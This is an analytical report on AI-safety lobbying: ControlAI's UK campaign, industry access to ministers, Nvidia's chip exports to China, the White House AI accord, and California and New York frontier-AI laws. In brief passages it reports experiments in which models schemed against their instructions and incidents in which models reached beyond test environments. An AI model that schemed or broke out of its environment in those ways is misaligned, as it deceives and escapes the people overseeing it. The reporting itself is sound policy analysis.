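The paper discloses a potential conflict of interest. Torchbearer Community collaborates with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff founded it and belong to it, and ControlAI was able to comment on a draft. The eight campaigns were hand-picked for variety. All were well known and fairly successful, so comparing ControlAI with them sets a demanding standard but doesn't show how an average campaign does.

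The bigger difficulty is that the campaigns counted different things, and two of them didn't count national legislators at all. Among MPs alone, the People's Pledge gained about seven a month and ControlAI about three, almost exactly the same as Zero Hour. ControlAI is ahead of Zero Hour only if the count includes peers. Its lead grows if the count also includes members of the devolved legislatures, who can't vote on a Westminster bill. The start date matters too, because the comparison begins in December 2024 but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would lengthen the period from 16 months to about 20.

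ControlAI did have fewer advantages than the People's Pledge. A wealthy Labour donor chaired the Pledge, Boris Johnson signed it within ten days, and most voters already wanted a referendum. Persuading some 46 MPs to take a position on a subject few of them knew much about is a good result for three people. But the paper also concludes that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options for anyone worried about extinction from AI. A comparison of recruitment speeds can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't estimate how much the signatures raised the chance of a law.

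The Big Ask shows how much a campaign's success can depend on the government. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 to win a law with binding climate targets. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs eventually signed a motion, which committed them to very little. Within 18 months the government had put a climate bill in its legislative program, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. After about the same time, ControlAI's campaign had an amendment on the order paper, and a few months later it had a bill that ministers refused to support. Friends of the Earth also had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament and a coalition of more than 100 organizations, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a real problem.

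### Whether contact changes votes

ControlAI's figures can't show what its signatories would have done without a briefing, but randomized field experiments can measure the effect of lobbying. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) describes one in New Hampshire, where supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill emailed randomly chosen state legislators. The emails had a substantial effect on how legislators voted.

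*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports more discouraging results. It covers four field experiments in two American state legislatures, none of which detected an effect from lobbying. State legislatures are small, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect, but they count against the idea that a good presentation reliably wins a vote.

The two papers don't necessarily conflict. New Hampshire's legislators have almost no staff and were hearing from members of the public about a bill they would soon vote on. A professional lobbyist's visit may tell a legislator less about what voters want. ControlAI has also tried emails. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000, usually when no vote was imminent, and lgonza estimates that these produced five to ten signatures.

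Both results are consistent with the 48.5% rate, which measures signatures rather than votes. No one knows whether the same people would defy their whips to vote for Sobel's bill. No American legislature, including New Hampshire's, has party discipline as strong as Westminster's.

### Researchers and advocates

Some advocates think the field spends far too little on this work. In a May 2025 post that García Martínez quotes, a writer using the name Mass_Driver estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. On this view, the main problem is that AI developers have bad incentives, and a paper can't change those incentives unless someone takes it to people with power.

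Mass_Driver's experiences in Washington give this some support. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The other side also has more people. Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though most of those companies lobby on many subjects besides AI.

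The three-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. It is one person's estimate, now well over a year old, and the jobs overlap, since Oxford's researchers brief MPs and ControlAI's advocates draft bills. More importantly, the right ratio depends on what the next person hired would achieve. García Martínez puts little emphasis on the number, although she agrees that advocacy urgently needs more resources. Her briefings rely on research, including experiments by Apollo Research, an AI testing organization, in which models schemed against their instructions.

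Another advocate is probably more useful than another researcher where officials haven't heard the basic facts. That was true of many offices in 2024 and may still be true in countries that no advocate has approached. Ministers in Westminster have now heard and rejected the case for a ban, and their objections are more specific. When the minister told Sobel that the cybersecurity bill already covered AI emergencies, checking his claim required research rather than another briefing. Someone had to work out which AI developers the bill regulates, and whether an order to one of them would apply to a model running in another company's data center.

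## Lobbying presidents, ministers and the European Commission

When Alex Sobel proposed his shutdown clause in the Commons, one minister's refusal was enough to defeat it. AI companies aim most of their British lobbying at ministers and senior officials, who have this power. A president, minister or European commissioner needs to consult only a few advisers before acting, and often doesn't need a vote. Lobbyists' conversations with them are private, so opponents may not hear of a request until the government has granted it.

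American export controls are an extreme case. Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule change and invite comments before it takes effect, but export-control rules are exempt. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology, relaxed its policy on selling AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on the day it was published, so nobody outside the administration had a formal chance to object first.

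### From a meeting to a rule

A lobbyist first needs access, which may come from an old relationship, a hired consultant, or something the official wants from the company, such as investment. The lobbyist then has to argue that the request serves a goal the official already has. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. A president who wants American companies to dominate can agree with that without caring about Nvidia's revenue.

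Lobbyists can also help their case by bringing a draft, such as a paragraph for an executive order or a condition for a licence, because officials short of time may use wording that already works. Once a decision is made, lobbyists have to follow up with the agency that carries it out. Trump announced the decision on Nvidia's H200 chips in a social media post on 8 December 2025. The bureau took five weeks to turn the post into a rule and then had to decide on each licence application, so a company that stopped lobbying after the post would have left others to influence the conditions.

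A company that gets its wording into the European Commission's draft still has to defend it for months in the European Parliament and the Council.

### Who gets the meetings

lgonza and a co-author used British transparency records to count AI-related ministerial meetings from late 2024 to the end of 2025. They found at least 530, including 314 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI. In DSIT's meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings there, and all the non-industry groups together had 28.

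The records give little detail about what was discussed. In its list for October to December 2025, DSIT (2026) gives the purpose of a meeting between Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Microsoft as "introductory meeting to discuss UK Tech landscape". The purpose of her meeting with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, is listed as "To discuss AI infrastructure". Neither entry shows whether the company asked for anything.

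DSIT (2025) lists meetings with Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft on 6 January 2025, and with Google the next day, about the objectives of the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government published the plan on 13 January, which left little time to rewrite it, so the minister may have been telling the companies about a finished plan and asking for their support. The companies could also have influenced the plan months earlier, in conversations with officials that ministerial records don't cover.

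The count of 530 is a lower bound because it omits special advisers and informal contacts, and even a complete list of meetings would measure only access. A low count also wouldn't prove that an industry wasn't lobbying. British ministers avoid meeting tobacco companies, but Transparency International UK found that four of the ten major tobacco and vaping companies hired consultant lobbyists, and at least nine sent evidence to the committee examining a bill on their products.

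American disclosures have the opposite gap, because they give spending and name the agencies a company contacted but don't name the official. In their filings for 2025, which cover every subject they lobbied on, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. The campaign group Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 people lobbying Washington on AI in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022, and the number is probably higher in 2026. The count also misses some of the most effective lobbyists. People who spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a client don't have to register, so a chief executive can press the president in person without being counted.

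The experiment by Kalla and Broockman suggests one reason why money and access go together. In the full results, published in 2016, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when a congressional office knew that the people asking to meet were donors. The experiment didn't include presidents or ministers, who meet far fewer strangers and often seek out large companies themselves.

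### The case for listening to companies

Companies argue that ministers need their expertise, and this is largely true. Officials can't write sensible rules for systems they don't understand, and much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies. A government thinking about using AI products should also question the people who make them. According to UKTN (2025), DSIT officials met Anthropic in December 2024 to discuss using AI agents in public services. They met Google at least eight times that quarter, more than any other company.

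Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, which is more critical of such meetings, found that ministers met executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft 90 times in the Labour government's first six months. Baroness Jones, a minister, told the Lords it was "as unfair as it is unfounded" to claim that the government listened only to big technology companies.

A company's expertise is a strong reason to listen to it about how its product works, but a weaker reason to listen to it about how strict the rules should be. A chipmaker knows how fast its chips are, but it profits if the government sets the export limit just above that speed. Officials can use a company's information without relying on its honesty. Under the January chip rule, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples from each shipment against the exporter's description.

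### Nvidia's H200 chips

Huang's lobbying had worked once before the H200 decision. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. After Huang met Trump that July, the administration assured Nvidia that it would allow the sales again. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that this led the White House to look for another chip that China would accept.

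Trump discussed chip purchases with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In early December Huang went to Washington to talk to Trump about export controls. Days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Han, reporting for the South China Morning Post, called the decision Nvidia's "latest lobbying win".

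Huang's months of lobbying probably mattered, but the White House also had its own reasons. Albergotti reports that some officials thought the controls had more or less failed, since Chinese companies had built excellent models anyway and Huawei was rapidly improving its chips. China could also retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had argued to a Senate subcommittee that the controls were working and that without them China might have been first to build a cluster of a million AI chips. He quoted the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had said that his company's problem was chip bans rather than money.

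Nvidia also asked for permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but Trump never granted it. Huang had the same access to the president for both requests. Most likely, he helped settle a question on which the White House already leaned toward his position, but couldn't persuade officials to go much further.

Under the January rule, the bureau reviewed each application for an H200 licence instead of refusing by default. Exporters had to certify that their sales to China wouldn't delay American orders or exceed half of what they had shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, but none had shipped.

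Shipments began later in the year, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending 25 October. By then Beijing was limiting imports, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to import them.

On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Beijing denies having tried to spy on him. Huang acknowledged an affair with the former executive and resigned on 12 November. Five days later Nvidia's interim chief executive told investors that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. She gave no reason, according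 to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

A year after granting Huang's request, Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to take Huang back, and they had done so by 23 November. Republicans and Democrats still accused Huang of endangering national security, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Huang testified that he had given the Megaspeed executive no sensitive information, and that Nvidia hadn't sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them.

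Nvidia stopped the shipments while the US government still allowed them. Beijing's import limits, the scandal and the prospect of investigations could each explain the decision, and nobody outside the company knows how much each mattered. Congress may now withdraw the permission. One proposal for the annual defense bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

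### Voluntary promises in Washington

Nvidia wanted the government to relax an existing rule. In both June and September 2026, Trump chose voluntary measures instead of imposing new safety duties on AI developers.

The first was Executive Order 14409, the June order on testing models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". But officials worried about security did get a clearinghouse for sharing information about AI and cybersecurity, and a classified system for measuring what advanced models can do (DirectEmployers, 2026).

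On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. They also promised to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the arrangement.

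Outside audits are a concession to people who doubt that companies can judge their own safety, but the terms are loose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the four commitments don't require anyone to publish the audit findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

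It's hard to say who lobbied whom, since the president and the companies signed the same document. Companies avoided a mandate, and Trump could claim to have acted on safety without asking Congress for a law. Outside events probably influenced the text as well. The promise that models won't hack into systems in unintended ways came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments.

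The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* includes an acknowledgment that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This may help supporters of binding rules. For example, a legislator with a bill on outside audits can ask each signatory why a promise it has already made shouldn't become a legal duty.

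### Delaying Europe's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on general-purpose models and on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to delay both sets of duties by two years. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed delaying only the high-risk duties, in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

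*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the final dates. Compared with the letter, they come to this:

| Duties | Original start | Delay requested | Delay granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | 2 years | None |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 years | 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 years | 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |

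The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The companies got much of what they had asked for, but frontier developers got no relief from the duties on their models.

The letter may have contributed little to the delay. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's program, also called for a pause to the high-risk rules in September 2025. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, and the Commission gave this as its main reason for the delay. Without them, the duties would have been difficult to enforce on time even if no company had complained.

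More than 100 civil society groups opposed the Omnibus. The final version benefits business, but from December 2026 it also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Once the Commission reopened the AI Act, legislators could add restrictions as well as remove them. The companies' gains should last longer than Nvidia's, because restoring the old dates would take another law.

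### What safety and security advocates have won

People who want tighter control of AI have also influenced heads of government. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, something many safety researchers had wanted. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), also lists fraud, discrimination and lost jobs among its concerns, so safety researchers weren't its only audience. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and later, in an order directed mainly at state AI laws, called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

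In May 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were all publicly warning about extreme risks from AI. Within weeks he announced an international summit on AI safety, and that autumn he created the institute that became the AI Security Institute. Scientists were giving similar warnings, so nobody can say how much the meeting influenced his decisions. The institute has survived two changes of prime minister, probably because later governments wanted to keep its staff and expertise, which gave it much more protection than Biden's reporting requirement had.

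Security advocates won a partial victory in November 2026, days after Huang resigned, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some American-owned buyers. The firm links the rule's timing to fears about chips reaching China and to predictions of tough questions from Congress. The advocates had made their case for years, and the scandal seems to have helped them succeed.

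The rule also shows how risky it is to rely on one agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that renting out computing power didn't count as an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over the practice. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. A company that had relied on the bureau's guidance lost that protection when officials elsewhere took over the drafting.

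The same document formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's broader system for limiting chip exports around the world. That is a loss for security advocates, and they may lose more. Unlike the January rule on the H200, the new rule has a 60-day comment period, so chipmakers and data center operators have until mid-January 2027 to ask for changes.

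## Getting a state AI law passed

A California AI bill needs a simple majority in two chambers and the governor's signature. A federal version would need 60 senators to get past a filibuster and the approval of a president who prefers voluntary promises. This difference largely explains why most binding AI safety law in the United States comes from the states.

California also has unusual leverage over the industry. When Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, he said that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state and that California might have to act alone if Congress didn't. A year later he signed a weaker bill, SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes him citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The two bills had the same author and subject, so comparing them shows fairly well what it took to get a law.

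### An author, sponsors and a small first draft

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and the outside groups promoting it are called its sponsors. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who later ran for Congress, authored both bills. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists the advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of the second.

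Wiener introduced the less contested parts of SB 53 first, which got the bill through the Senate 37–0 in May 2025. That version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. He added the main duties on AI developers in July, after the bill had reached the Assembly. The Senate passed the amended bill 29–8 in September.

Nearly 50 organizations supported SB 53, including AI safety groups, the state's labor federation, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the University of California. Legislators who have never thought about AI catastrophes may still want to please the unions. The Senate analysis lists only eight opponents, all business groups, while SB 1047 had attracted 165, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. The list of eight is incomplete,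 since the analysis also reprints a letter opposing the bill from a ninth group, the Chamber of Progress. Opposition had still clearly shrunk, though SB 53 was also a narrower bill than SB 1047.

### How SB 1047 was amended and vetoed

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a very large model, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Early drafts also created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance on what the safety plans should contain.

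In July 2024, Anthropic told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if she accepted a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a company for an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like. Its own plan was less than a year old, and using it for the first time had exposed many ambiguities. It proposed that companies write their own plans, face penalties for hiding or misrepresenting them, and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

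This approach gives companies room to experiment, but it relies on the threat of a lawsuit after a disaster. That threat is weaker if the damage would bankrupt the company anyway, and it does nothing for the victims of a catastrophe that money can't repair.

Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's changes in August. They removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the new text was halfway between the original bill and the version it had suggested. It now thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it wasn't certain.

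Committees had also strengthened parts of the bill. *SB 1047*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes amendments requiring outside audits from 2028, and the final text moved the start date up to 2026.

The concessions did not win over most opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports, while Elon Musk joined Anthropic in cautious support. Eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto it, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote again that substantial problems remained. Opponents could therefore tell Newsom, a Democrat, that the bill worried people in his own party as well as technology companies.

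The Senate passed SB 1047 by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber but hasn't done so since 1979, so in practice Wiener's next bill needed Newsom's approval.

The Senate passed the two bills by almost identical final votes, 29–9 and 29–8. Wiener already had a majority in 2024, so the gain from weakening his bill was the governor's signature.

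### The two bills compared

The left-hand column describes *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) as the Legislature sent it to Newsom. The right-hand column describes the signed law as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or of expensively fine-tuned versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
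| Testing | Test before release and keep records that let others repeat the tests; release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk; hire an outside auditor every year | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize risk assessments when releasing a model |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down before training starts | No requirement |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; the state could sue for damages | No new liability for harm |
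| Reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for repeat violations, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |

If the computation for training a model cost $1 billion, a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost its developer $100 million, a hundred times the maximum penalty under SB 53.

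*San Francisco Public Press* divides SB 53's $1 million maximum fine by the 50 victims that define a catastrophe to get $20,000 a life. This is a little unfair to the law, because the fine punishes a company for failing to publish, report or follow its framework. Victims can still sue under existing negligence law, though without the clearer duty of care that SB 1047 would have set.

SB 53 does bind companies in some ways. A developer can be fined for breaking the framework it publishes, whereas breaking a voluntary promise damages only its reputation. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise rarely hear about. But the law is weak in that each company writes its own framework and may loosen it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

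Anthropic had warned in its August 2024 letter that if transparency were the only requirement, companies could declare very weak practices and risk only public disapproval. A year later, it was the only large developer to publicly support SB 53, which has this weakness.

### What the companies got and what the experts got

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticized the bill. The group's June 2025 report didn't endorse any bill, but Wiener based the new parts of SB 53 on its recommendations.

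Three of SB 53's measures closely match the report's recommendations: public information about how developers assess and reduce risk, an incident system that combines compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, and protection for whistleblowers who reveal dangers that break no existing law. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called these rules "evidence-generating policy", meaning they would help legislators decide what to regulate later. This approach answered one of Newsom's complaints about SB 1047, that it lacked a basis in evidence.

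Other provisions of SB 53 match Anthropic's letter of July 2024. Anthropic had asked legislators to extend the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days, and SB 53 allows 15 days. It had also objected to whistleblower protections for contractors and to making cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. SB 1047 kept both requirements, but SB 53 omits them. SB 53 also creates no new regulator, and its penalties mostly cover the kinds of conduct that Anthropic had been willing to see punished.

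These requests came a year before SB 53's safety provisions, so the claim that Anthropic influenced them passes a hoop test. But this isn't proof, because other companies had also objected to SB 1047, and Senator Scott Wiener could have worked out for himself why it had failed. Anthropic also failed to get a liability rule it had wanted. Its 2024 proposal made developers share liability for a catastrophe if their safety plans were poor, but SB 53 adds no new liability, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office. The law is therefore weaker on liability than what Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, had offered to accept.

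Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do little to explain why he signed SB 53. He had said that bad actors should face "severe consequences", and had criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its revenue test exempts smaller companies from most duties. *San Francisco Public Press* counts just five Bay Area companies that the law regulates: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the California Governor's Office praised its "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). His objection to narrow coverage seems to have mattered much less than the burden on the companies.

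### Two weeks of closed-door amendments

SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the expert report to add requirements, including yearly outside audits (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The audits would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop.

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee with about 260 others. Twice a year this committee decides in private which bills to send to the full Assembly and which to hold indefinitely in its "suspense file". The committee released SB 53 with amendments on 29 August, and dozens more changes followed on 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted.

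| Provision | Before these amendments | In the signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is managing these risks |
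| Revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | State technology department recommends; the Legislature must act |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change clearly made the law stricter. At a hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had asked Wiener where the figure of 100 came from.

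The change to the reporting rule for stolen weights may matter most. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis, of the Future of Life Institute, told *San Francisco Public Press* that a theft should therefore be a "huge red flag" for the authorities. Under the signed law, a developer that discovers a theft does not have to report it until someone gets hurt, when a warning is of little use.

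The expert report can't be the reason audits were removed, because outside assessment was one of its main recommendations, so somebody with influence must have objected. Wiener's spokesman said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. Anthropic had given technical assistance, and Wiener had talked to TechNet, an industry trade group. Successive drafts show exactly what changed in those two weeks but almost nothing about who changed it, and when the newspaper asked who was behind particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer.

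Industry critics still thought SB 53 went too far. The Chamber of Progress argued that "catastrophic risk" was too vague and that published safety reports could reveal weaknesses to attackers. It also feared that compliance would push AI development out of the state. The law partly addresses the concern about attackers by letting companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Unlike SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety plan, SB 53 gives the state no such right, so a regulator may have to trust the company's claim that a redaction was necessary.

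Diane Dixon, a Republican Assembly member, asked Wiener how he knew the bill wouldn't stifle innovation. He replied that a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction, and that his bill was "very light touch". Many of his supporters in 2024 had wanted a stricter bill.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in 2026. Much like SB 1047, the bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $30 million for repeat violations, and officials could read most of what a company had redacted. Developers had to report the theft or escape of a model if there was evidence of increased risk, even if it hadn't yet hurt anyone.

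When Newsom signed SB 53, *San Francisco Public Press* suggested that the New York bill may have withstood lobbying better, but Governor Kathy Hochul hadn't yet acted on it. New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if legislators promise to amend it the following year, and Hochul did this in December 2025. The final version dropped the prohibition on risky releases and borrowed much of its text from SB 53. The maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which cut the top penalty by a factor of ten, as in California.

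New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that Anthropic had opposed in California. It also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Having a California law to copy probably made it easier for Hochul to sign a bill, but it also gave companies an argument against anything stricter.

Illinois legislators took up the independent audit requirement that California had deleted. SB 315 provides for someone outside the company to check whether it is doing what it claims. Without audits, California's attorney general has to learn that a developer has broken its framework from a whistleblower, a journalist or the developer itself. However, a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may look for a lenient one.

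### When companies support a bill

OpenAI and Anthropic have backed two California bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defense against some lawsuits. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct.

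A company may support an AI bill because it sincerely wants rules, because it wants its competitors to bear costs it already bears, or because it hopes a mild law will prevent a harsher one. Its support therefore doesn't necessarily mean the bill has become worthless, as advocates sometimes assume. They can better judge whether the bill has been weakened by asking what the company would have to do differently under it, and whether the company would get anything in return.

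By this test, AB 1405 places very little burden on developers on its own, because most of its duties fall on auditors and SB 53 doesn't require audits. It would matter more alongside a law that did, since auditors would have to be prevented from selling favorable results. A company's support for AB 1405 is therefore weak evidence that it accepts compulsory audits, and its position on a bill like SB 315 is better evidence.

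SB 813, as first written, would have given certified AI developers valuable legal protection. The benefit to the public would have depended on how demanding the certifiers were. If certifiers had competed for customers by lowering their standards, developers would have gained that protection without becoming safer.

Anthropic sought to weaken Wiener's SB 1047 but also gave it cautious support. It asked legislators to remove a good deal from the bill, and most of what it disliked was gone from Wiener's later bill, SB 53. But after winning some of its changes to SB 1047 in August 2024, it told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having, while Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted no bill at all. If Newsom had agreed with Anthropic and signed SB 1047, California would now have audits, a shutdown requirement and much larger penalties.

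### Connecticut, Colorado and Utah

Governors sometimes sign AI bills over industry objections, as Connecticut's Ned Lamont did in 2026 when he signed SB 5 although a trade group had asked for a veto. He had opposed broader AI bills in 2024 and 2025, both of which failed, so signing this one was a change. A group that requests a veto late in the process has often failed to get what it wanted from the legislature, but the request is weak evidence of how many amendments the group won earlier.

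In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It was often described as the first comprehensive state AI law. Developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite doubts, and businesses then campaigned for changes. Legislators first postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, so the original duties never took effect.

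Colorado's law reached thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, many of whom could complain to a local legislator, while SB 53 affects a handful of very large companies. This may be one reason IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* predicted more transparency laws, while comprehensive ones struggled against business resistance. Targeting so few companies makes a law easier to pass, but it leaves out most of the uses of AI that affect people now.

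In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The White House objected, and the bill was withdrawn in 2026. Republican state leaders find it harder to refuse a request from Trump's administration than Democrats in California or New York do, because he leads their party.

### What developers must do now

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

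| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

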